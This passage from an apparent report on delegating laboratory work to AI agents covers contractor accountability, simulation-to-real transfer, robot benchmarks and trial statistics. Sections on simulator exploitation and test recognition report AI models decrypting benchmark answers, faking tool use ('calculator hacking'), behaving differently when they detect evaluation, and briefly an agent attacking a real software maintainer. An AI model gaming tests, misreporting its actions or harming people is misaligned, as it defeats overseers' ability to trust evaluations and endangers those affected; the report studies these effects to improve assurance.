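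It may also be unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that a person who approves something can be questioned and punished, and may have legal and professional duties. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. The courier's contract should therefore name the laboratory as the hiring party and give a person to contact. It should also specify who pays for spoiled buffer, how long the manager has to object, what evidence both sides must keep and who decides a dispute. Zhu and Cai found no general protocol for hiring, paying and checking people across institutions as of the end of August 2026.

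### Testing accountability proposals on a lying contractor

Suppose the courier company skips the cold box, invents a temperature record that reads 4–6 °C, and has its agent mark the task "completed". Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would deal with this lie in different ways:

| Proposal | What it adds | What happens to the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Signed delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Proof of who authorised the errand | It passes, because the company really did have permission |
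| Signed work, as in JACS's *A2A Quickstart* | Proof of which key signed the record, and that nobody has changed it since | It passes, but the company will find it harder to deny having sent the record |
| Escrow, with liability passing up the chain (Tomašev and colleagues) | A financial penalty, and a contractor who answers for its subcontractors | It passes unless someone detects it |
| "Decoupled evidence" (Dykstra) | For the courier, a sealed logger that the laboratory owns and reads | The logger exposes it, unless someone has tampered with the logger or kept it colder than the bottles |

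Dykstra also sets six conditions for relying on a system that nobody fully understands: a bounded scope with stated assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, assigned responsibility, visible unknowns, the ability to intervene, and upkeep as things change. The company's false package could appear to meet most of them. Listing the unknowns would help only if the laboratory wrote the list itself, for instance by noting that every temperature reading came from the company. Dykstra proposed these conditions for software security, and this report extends them to couriers.

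Escrow works only if lying costs the contractor more than it saves. Let $W$ be the fee, $F$ any deposit the contractor would forfeit, and $g$ the money saved by skipping the cold box. If the manager rejects a spoiled delivery with probability $d$ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability $f$, lying does not pay when

$$(d - f)(W + F) > g.$$

Suppose the fee is €30, skipping the cold box saves €10, and the manager rejects 10% of spoiled deliveries and 2% of good ones. With escrow alone, the left side is €2.40, less than the €10 saved, so lying is profitable. A €100 deposit raises the left side to €10.40, which is just enough to deter lying, but honest couriers would then risk losing €130 if the manager wrongly rejected a good delivery. If a laboratory-owned logger raised the detection rate to 50%, the left side would be €14.40 without any deposit.

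## What success in a simulated environment shows about the real one

Transfer validity is how far a result in a simulated environment supports a claim about its target, the real environment it represents. It depends on the claim as well as the simulator. For example, a laboratory's agent may simulate filling a plate before the robot handles any buffer. The simulation may reliably predict that the robot's arm will not hit the plate, but provide no evidence about how much liquid each well will receive.

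As with other evidence of success, its strength is a ratio, here worked out separately for each possible fault $F$, such as a collision or an underfilled well:

$$\frac{P(\text{passes in simulation} \mid \text{no } F)}{P(\text{passes in simulation} \mid F)}$$

If the simulator omits whatever causes a fault, a plan with that fault passes as often as a good one, so passing is not evidence that the plan lacks the fault. Success in the simulator may also not carry over to the real environment because the agent exploits an error in the simulator, or because it recognises a test and behaves differently.

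### Four kinds of simulation

| Kind | Example in the laboratory job | What it reproduces | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied website or desktop | A replica of the supplier's shop | Pages, forms and a database that testers control | Bot checks, changing pages, other customers |
| Tool imitated by a language model | A model that answers as the inventory API would | The form and wording of plausible replies | A dependable record of earlier calls |
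| Robot or physics simulator | A virtual liquid handler | Shapes, positions and forces that someone programmed | Wear, and any liquid behaviour nobody programmed |
| World generated by a learned model | Predicted video of the robot at work | How the scene will probably look after each movement | Objects out of view, and causes that a camera cannot see |

Simulations have advantages over live tests. Testers can reset a copy of an online shop to the same state after every run, so each agent gets the same task. Live sites change too quickly for that, and *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks on live websites expired within a year. A simulator can also expose hidden state, such as the true volume in every well, and testers can rehearse rare failures without losing a sample. For example, they can block a pipette tip in every run, even if that happens only once a month on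 the real robot.

Testers can also vary one thing at a time. *WebPageBench* (2026) changes how a web page implements a single control and keeps the task the same. If an agent then fails, the control is the likely cause. An average score over ordinary websites doesn't show whether the agent struggled with an awkward control or misunderstood the task.

### Copied websites and live ones

WebArena tests agents on self-hosted copies of shops, forums and other websites. In the original study, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks and humans completed 78.24%. OSWorld gives agents 369 tasks on virtual computers that testers can reset. In its original study, the best agent completed less than 12.2% of tasks and humans completed 72.4%.

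Agents have since improved greatly on these tests. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the top agent had reached 90.2% by August, and Claude Fable 5 86.0%. Scores on the harder OSWorld 2.0 depend heavily on whether partly finished tasks earn credit. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% under strict scoring, on a modified version of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% also includes partial credit and covers only a subset of tasks that runs offline. Partial credit can overstate an agent's practical value, since a manager who wants an order placed gains little if the agent only fills the basket.

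Live websites are harder for agents than simulated ones. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites and found success rates far below those that developers had reported on an earlier live test. Most of the recent agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best success rate of 42.3% on the same tasks, by GPT-5.

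Subtracting 42.3% from 90.2% would not measure the gap between copied and live environments, because the tasks, models and dates all differ. *WebChoreArena* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It tested three models on tedious chores in copied websites and on 70 chores of the same kind on real ones:

| Model | Copied sites | Live sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
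| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The two stronger models each lost about a third of their success rate on live sites. The models ranked in the same order, but only five tasks separated GPT-5 from Gemini on the live sites, so the matching order is weaker evidence than it seems. The live tasks were also different, and some of the drop may come from their difficulty. All three models are more than a year old, and the gap between simulated and live performance may have changed since.

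A failure on a live site is also hard to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the agent may have lacked the ability, or the site may have blocked it or left out information it needed. Many sites in the *WebChoreArena* comparison blocked agents for security reasons. Those blocks are noise to someone comparing models, but they are real failures to the laboratory manager, because an agent cannot buy the buffer if the supplier's website blocks it, however capable it is.

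Replicas also leave out the people a purchase or message would affect. Zhu and Cai therefore warn against treating success on a replica as evidence that an agent will operate safely on live accounts.

### Tools imitated by a language model

Building a working copy of every service takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, a safety test that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses a language model to simulate each tool's replies. Testers can then look for risky behaviour with tools that would be dangerous to connect, or that nobody has built. A failure in such a test is a valid warning only if the real tool would have allowed the same harmful action.

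An imitated tool can contradict itself, for example by confirming an order for two bottles and then returning an empty order history ten calls later. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes imitating tools as prone to hallucination and inconsistent state tracking, and converts real tool servers into ordinary program code instead. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones from the same starting state. Its weaker simulator returned generic error messages, while its code-based tools reproduced each server's own error codes and formats. This matters because an agent's next step often depends on the error it receives.

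Hand-coded copies of real services also need checking. *ClawsBench* (2026) imitates Gmail, Slack and three other office services, and compares the copies with recorded replies from real accounts. The comparison revealed 11 recurring classes of bugs and 65 quirks of the real services that a copy had to reproduce.

The most direct test of transfer comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release:

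1. They took real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. A grader model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies.
4. After release, the same grader counted them in real traffic.

Across three releases, the simulation's predicted rates and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Assuming that rates would not change from the previous model did about as well overall, although the simulation was better for most behaviours whose rates changed by half or more.

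Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Differences in what users asked mattered less.

The researchers also tested simulated tools on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at that moment, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The judge then picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same flaws. A laboratory could use this method cheaply by giving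 a simulated supplier a file of past orders and real error messages.

### How to compare simulated and real robots

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers test transfer by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. Let $S_i$ be policy $i$'s simulated success rate, $R_i$ its real one, and $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ the averages over $n$ policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two rates follow a straight line:

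$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2 \sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation is the same measure calculated on ranks instead of rates.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) gives more weight to serious ranking errors. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order, then averages these differences:

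$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

Zero means the simulator ranked every pair correctly. None of these measures detects a simulator that uniformly overestimates real performance. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robot policies in a generated world, checks for this using the mean bias error, the average of $S_i - R_i$.

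Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time on the real robot, and 60%, 40% and 45% in simulation. The Pearson correlation is high, at 0.84, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.5 because the second and third policies swap ranks in simulation. The MMRV is about 0.07, since those two differ by only 10 points in reality. The simulated rates underestimate all three policies, with a mean bias of −15 points.

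### What robot comparisons found

*DREAM* (2026), *SO-101 Bench* (2026), *X2Real* (2026) and *MANIGUARD* (2026) compare simulators with real robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) makes the same comparison, using video generated by a learned model as the simulator.

| Study | What it compared | Trend or ranking | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DREAM* | Three policies on two tasks | $r$ = 0.98 and 0.99; MMRV = 0 | Simulation mostly 7–14 points too low |
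| *SO-101 Bench* | Several policies in paired episodes | Comparisons between policies carried over | Simulation 9–31 points too high |
| *X2Real* | One policy on many tasks | $r$ = 0.96 on general tasks, 0.84 overall | Low in simulation on three precision tasks |
| *MANIGUARD* | Three policies in four settings | $r$ = 0.91 for task success | Not the aim of the comparison |
| Veo study | Eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction | Ranked accurately | Simulation too low |

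Simulators are better at comparing policies than at predicting how often a policy will succeed. The predicted success rate can be too high or too low, so a laboratory has to measure the bias of its own simulator. In *DREAM* and the Veo study, the real robots did better than the simulated ones, so *SO-101 Bench*'s advice to read simulated success as an upper bound would be wrong for both.

Some of the high correlations also rest on very few policies. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. For this reason, *H2RBench* (2026), which compares four methods on each task, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. The Veo study ranks eight policies, so a random ranking is very unlikely to be correct.

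An average can also hide differences between individual simulated and real attempts. In *SO-101 Bench*, 56% to 91% of paired episodes had the same outcome in both environments, depending on the policy. In 57 pairs the robot succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 only in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Although the simulation looked right, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily pushed it out of place.

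In *X2Real*, a robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot usually succeeded on the first try, while the simulated one often needed several. A failed try does more harm in precision tasks, and the simulation's results were worse on those. Similar real and simulated success rates on an easy task are therefore weak evidence about a harder one.

The most worrying result for assurance is that *MANIGUARD* found essentially no correlation (0.09) between simulated and real rates of safety violations, such as knocking over an object while opening a drawer. In six comparisons, one policy was safer than another in simulation, but only two of those rankings held on the real robot. With only twelve data points, chance could have had a large effect on these results, and one policy did knock over the object in both environments. Still, a laboratory that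 uses a simulator to choose the policy that completes the most plates has no good reason to assume that this policy also spills the least.

### Generated worlds

The Veo study gave its video model an instruction and the first images from a robot's four cameras. The policy then acted inside the predicted video for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. This method avoids programming the shape and weight of every object, but it means that people judge success by what the video shows. A video model can show a full well without representing any volume that a program could query.

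Project Eden, a research preview from the company VAST, is meant to preserve objects in generated worlds when they are out of view. It stores objects in a structured record and generates only their appearance. As of the end of August, Zhu and Cai had found no independent test of it.

They recommend testing generated worlds with interventions instead of judging them by selected videos. Testers could hide an object for a long time, return to a place from a conflicting viewpoint, or change one cause without changing how anything looks. They could also check whether quantities are conserved. If a simulated robot removes 100 microlitres from a reservoir holding 1,000, the reservoir should still hold 900, even after being off camera.

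### Agents that exploit the simulator

Simulator errors are more dangerous when an agent searches for plans that score well. Suppose a plan's simulated score is its real quality plus some error. Picking the highest-scoring of a hundred plans then favours plans with large positive errors. This happens even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat, and more capable agents are better at finding these errors. A simulator that predicts ordinary plans well can therefore still overrate the plan the agent selects.

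The agent can also exploit the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. Those answers were correct, but they were not evidence that Claude could find such facts by searching.

Testers can check whether an agent is exploiting the simulator by changing something that should not affect a real solution. If the agent's protocol succeeds only when the simulated plate is at one exact position, or only with one version of the physics software, the agent has probably adapted to the simulator.

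### Agents that recognise a test

Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of tests, and classified 5.38% of the records from real use as tests. It classified 5.12% of the records from the simulated deployment described above as tests, so starting from real conversations removed most of the clues.

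An ability to recognise tests when asked does not mean that a model acts on it. In late 2026, developers and outside researchers reported several measurements that come closer to behaviour:

- In cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. A judge model made the link from readings of the model's internal state.
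- Forkast reports that the testing company Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the two companies' models. They also do not show how much better or worse the models would have behaved in real use. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic's system card does not estimate this difference. OpenAI acknowledges the same limit for Astra and warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

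Experiments that change what a model knows about the test give mixed results. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they added it. This result suggests that tests make models look safer than they are.

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised its success rate, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for models that most often guessed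 the objective wrong.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the model may have responded to the objective, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, rather than to the mention of a test.

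The evidence suggests that current models often recognise tests and that this can change what they do. The direction of the change depends on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test, so the evidence does not support a standard correction to test results. A delegator would need to compare the same agent's decisions in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. An agent that expects tests may also treat real people as simulated, a danger illustrated by Mythos 5's attack on a real software maintainer.

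### Checking the dry run of the plate

For the plate, the laboratory can largely remove the problem of test recognition. The agent writes a program, the simulator runs it, and the harness sends exactly the same program to the robot, so the agent cannot behave differently on the second run. The simulator may still model the liquid inaccurately.

Suppose the buffer contains glycerol, which makes it 2.5 times as viscous as water. When a pipette draws up liquid, the flow lags behind the plunger. In a simplified model, a tip set to draw volume $V_0$ contains

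$$V(t) = V_0\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

after waiting $t$ seconds in the liquid, where $\tau$ grows in proportion to viscosity. Take $\tau$ as 0.1 seconds for water and 0.25 for the buffer. A simulator without viscosity fills the tip at once, whatever the wait. For a target of 100 microlitres, the tip would draw:

| Wait in the liquid | Simulator | Real robot, water | Real robot, buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
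| 0.1 s | 100 µl | 63.2 µl | 33.0 µl |
| 0.5 s | 100 µl | 99.3 µl | 86.5 µl |
| 1.5 s | 100 µl | 100.0 µl | 99.8 µl |

If the agent's program waits 0.5 seconds, every simulated well reaches its target and every real well ends up 13.5% short. A thousand simulated runs would all pass without revealing the shortfall, because repetition reduces only random error. If the manager also asks for a faster run, the agent can cut the wait to 0.1 seconds. This saves 38 seconds over 96 wells and still passes in the simulator, but the real wells would be two thirds empty.

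A counterfactual probe exposes the omission without using any buffer. The tester changes one cause and checks whether the result responds as it should. Here, the technician makes the simulated liquid ten times as viscous and runs the program again. If the wells still fill to exactly 100 microlitres, the simulator does not account for viscosity, and its volume results can't be relied on for thick liquids. The simulation may still be good evidence that the arm will not hit the plate.

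Once the simulator includes viscosity, the agent could tune its program to the viscosities it has practised on. Testers guard against this by withholding some of the dynamics (the rules by which the environment responds to an action). For example, the agent might develop its program with thin liquids, and the testers would then run it with a thicker one. A program that waits a fixed time could fail this test, while one that weighs each batch of wells and tops them up could pass.

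Both checks run inside the simulator, so neither can show that the simulator's value for the buffer is right. For that, the laboratory needs paired real trials, in which the same program runs from the same starting conditions in both environments. Matching those conditions can be difficult. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a robot benchmark, attempted it for only one task because recreating the exact objects, textures and camera positions is laborious. Eight wells of buffer are easier to match. If the technician measures 86.5 microlitres in each, the formula gives $\tau$ = 0.25 seconds, which can go into the simulator. A second trial with a different wait would then test whether the corrected simulator predicts a result that nobody used to adjust it.

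The liquid in these trials must flow like the buffer. A technician who used water to save buffer would measure 99.3 microlitres after the same half-second wait, conclude that the simulator was accurate, and approve the program that underfills the plate.

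## Staged trials and the number of trials needed

Estimating how often the real robot will spoil a plate takes repeated runs, even though a few measured wells can correct a simulator's value for viscosity. The earliest runs carry the most risk because nobody yet knows how the robot behaves. A staged trial limits this risk by increasing exposure to real consequences in steps, each of which starts only after the previous one has met a set criterion.

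### Four conditions for each stage

The laboratory should write down four conditions before a stage starts:

- The entry criterion is what must be true beforehand, such as "the program has passed every simulated run".
- The exposure limit caps what the stage can damage, such as "one plate at a time, with no irreplaceable samples".
- The stop condition is an event that halts the trial at once, such as "the arm touches the plate".
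- The exit criterion is the result that opens the next stage, such as "60 plates in a row with every well within 5% of its target".

An underfilled well counts against the exit criterion but need not halt the trial, whereas a collision halts it even if every plate so far was perfect. Zhu and Cai want laboratories to register stop conditions in advance. Otherwise, a technician who has watched 50 good plates may dismiss a failure on the next one as a faulty tip.

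### Stages for robots and for software

For physical equipment, Zhu and Cai propose a sequence that ends with longer unattended running, more kinds of device or more experimental freedom. Each stage can miss certain failures:

| Stage | In the laboratory | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded or simulated state | The agent's program runs on a virtual robot, including with unusual and hostile inputs | Anything the recording or simulator leaves out |
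| Real hardware, inert materials | The robot dispenses a harmless liquid under tight limits, and a separate instrument measures the result | Effects of the real ingredients, such as foaming |
| Bounded procedures under supervision | The robot prepares real plates while an expert watches | Errors the expert corrects before they do damage |
| Injected faults | A technician blocks a tip, spoils a calibration or makes two sensors disagree | Faults nobody thought to inject |
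| Longer unattended running | The robot works overnight | Slow wear, and events too rare for the hours run |

Software has similar stages, which the laboratory could use for the buffer order:

| Stage | In the laboratory | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent receives last year's requests, and staff compare its proposed orders with the real ones | How the supplier would have responded to a different order |
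| Running beside the live system | The agent receives today's requests, but the harness logs its orders instead of sending them | Anything that happens after an order goes through |
| A small share of traffic | The agent handles one real order in 20 | Rare requests, and problems that appear only at scale |
| Gradual expansion | The share rises to a quarter, then to all orders | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

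The laboratory should count a run as a failure if a supervisor rescues it, because a robot that needed help on 5 of 60 plates has not shown that it can prepare 60 plates alone.

Injected faults should have their own stage because agents often fail after something else has gone wrong. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Across 14 models, an average of 80% of failures were classified as failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. A trial where every tool works would miss many of these failures.

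### How many clean trials a claim needs

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, it succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. An agent that succeeds on 90% of trials succeeds eight times in a row with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%. To have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of trials.

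A delegator usually has the opposite problem, which is to infer an unknown failure rate $q$ from a set of clean trials. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without seeing a particular complication. For smaller numbers, solving the equation exactly is more accurate.

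| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate of one in a thousand or worse would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. A failure rate of one in a thousand may also be too high, since a laboratory that runs 20 jobs a day would see a failure about every 50 days.

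### Repeated success in tau-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. Programmers had long used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, because they can test ten solutions and keep one that works. The pass^k measure is more relevant to a manager who uses an agent to place orders, since the manager cannot place ten orders and keep the best.

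If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. If nine of ten trials succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 80%.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight trials of a task, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and the trials independent, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was higher because GPT-4o succeeded reliably at some tasks and almost never at others.

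Li and colleagues found the same pattern in current models, which attempted each task 20 times from the same starting state:

| Model | Average success | Tasks with at least one success | Tasks with 20 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on nearly half the tasks. These figures imply an average success rate of only about 36% on the rest. A manager therefore needs to know which group the buffer order belongs to, and the overall average does not show this.

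### Trials that are not independent

When the outcome depends mostly on the task, repeating the task adds little information about the agent's average success rate. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, which means it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed all three. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not succeed on all three attempts at any task.

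Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If $n$ trials come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5's average over 10,140 runs. About 610 independent runs would have given the same precision, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 between attempts at the same task. Testing 500 new tasks would therefore improve the estimate of the average a lot, while another 20 attempts at each existing task would add little.

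The same problem arises with plates, because the wells on a plate share a calibration, a batch of liquid and often a tip. Sixty plates contain 5,760 wells, but with a correlation of 0.5 between wells on the same plate, they would count as only about 120 independent wells. Sixty clean plates therefore don't show that the failure rate is below about one well in 2,000, as they would if all the wells were independent. Correlation also means that failures can occur together, since one bad calibration can spoil every plate in an overnight run.

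The calculation also assumes that later use resembles the trials. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that τ-bench tasks take only minutes, so they do not show how reliability changes as tasks get longer. Conditions can also change after the trials. A supplier may redesign its website, or a liquid that flowed well in summer may thicken in a cold room in winter. Attackers are harder to allow for because they choose the conditions. If one planted message in a thousand redirects the agent, an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

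### The limits of testing for rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a long period without failure can justify. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is

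$$P(\text{no failure for } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is 50%. Safety requirements for passenger aircraft allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The same observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, for the chance of another billion to reach 50%.

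Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time to the next failure increased less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

Faster computers have made very large simulated tests affordable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, respond that the main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the checker that judges the results. If the checker catches only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay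 for.

One way around the limit is to avoid needing such a reliable agent. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protective systems.

A laboratory can do the same with an interlock. Suppose trials show that the arm moves dangerously in at most one run in 100, and separate tests show that the interlock fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous movement gets past the interlock in at most roughly one run in 100,000. The two sets of tests take about 3,300 trials, while testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000. The estimate would be far too optimistic if a single power fault could both make the arm's controller malfunction and disable the interlock.

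### What trials cost in each environment

The same 3,000 trials can cost almost nothing or more than half a million euros. The figures below assume that a software trial takes two minutes, a courier charges €30, and a real plate takes 20 minutes and uses €10 of materials:

| Environment | Cost of 3,000 trials | Realistic number |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy of the inventory API | 100 machine-hours, or one night on ten copies | Thousands |
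| Live supplier account | €552,000 at €184 per order | About 20 |
| Hired courier | €90,000 | About 20 |
| Simulated plate | 100 machine-hours | Thousands |
| Real plate | €30,000 and 1,000 hours at the robot | One or two hundred |

With enough money and staff, a robot study can run thousands of trials. Zhu and Cai report that the study of RT-2, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, included 6,000 evaluation trials. The trials tested how well the robot handled new objects and instructions, so they were not 6,000 repetitions of one procedure.

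After 20 live orders without a failure, the laboratory can rule out only failure rates above 14%. It can still limit the loss from each failure by capping the card at €200. Thousands of trials on a test copy can provide evidence about errors that the copy reproduces, such as choosing the wrong item code. The live orders have to test what the copy lacks, such as the real payment page.

### A trial plan for the robot

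Suppose the laboratory wants to show that the robot spoils fewer than 5% of plates. A plate counts as spoiled if the volume in any well is more than 5% off its target. The technician adds a dye to the liquid and measures each well with a plate reader, which detects how much light the dye absorbs.

| Stage | Entry criterion | Exposure limit | Stop condition | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
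| Simulation | Staff have fixed the program and checked the liquid settings | No real equipment | A simulated collision | 3,000 varied runs without a collision |
| Inert liquid | Simulation passed; balance and plate reader calibrated | 20 plates, with the arm at half speed | The arm touches a plate | No spoiled plates |
| Supervised runs | Inert trials passed; technician at the bench | 60 plates with real buffer but no samples | Contact, a leak or the wrong liquid | No spoiled plates |
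| Injected faults | Supervised runs passed | 60 plates: six faults, ten times each | The robot continues in a way that could cause damage | The robot stops or reports the fault every time |
| Unattended runs | Fault trials passed; door interlock tested | Five plates a night | Any spoiled plate or unexplained stop | 60 more clean plates |

The inert liquid should be a glycerol solution as thick as the buffer. The arm can travel slowly, but the pipette must work at its normal speed, because slower pipetting could hide underfilling.

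The middle three stages use 140 plates, which cost €1,400 and take about 47 hours. The 60 clean supervised plates support the 5% bound. If the unattended plates are also clean and the conditions are comparable, the combined 120 plates lower the bound to about 2.5%.

A robot whose true rate of spoiled plates is only 1% still has a 45% chance of failing this test, which requires 60 supervised plates without a failure. The laboratory could instead plan for 93 plates and allow one failure, but it has to choose before the trial starts. If it begins with 60 and extends to 93 only after a failure, a robot that spoils 5% of plates has about a 7% chance of passing, up from about 5%.

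The fault trials support weaker claims. After ten correct responses to a blocked tip, the robot's miss rate for that fault could still be as high as 26%. Pooling all 60 trials would lower that limit to 5%, but the lower limit might not hold for each fault, because the robot may detect an open door every time and a blocked tip only sometimes.

Even with a 5% bound on the failure rate, a laboratory that prepares one plate a week could spoil two or three a year. That may be acceptable if a plate costs €10, but not if it holds irreplaceable samples. The technician can reduce the loss by checking the volumes before adding the samples.

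### Evidence from AI-run laboratories

Early tests of laboratory agents showed that they could complete some tasks, but not how often they would succeed. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, demonstrated Coscientist on six tasks, including optimising palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, reactions that chemists use to join carbon-based molecules. According to *AutoLabs*, a paper on another laboratory agent, Coscientist's GPT-4 planner breaks down the goal, looks up the equipment's documentation and sends commands to cloud laboratories and liquid handlers.

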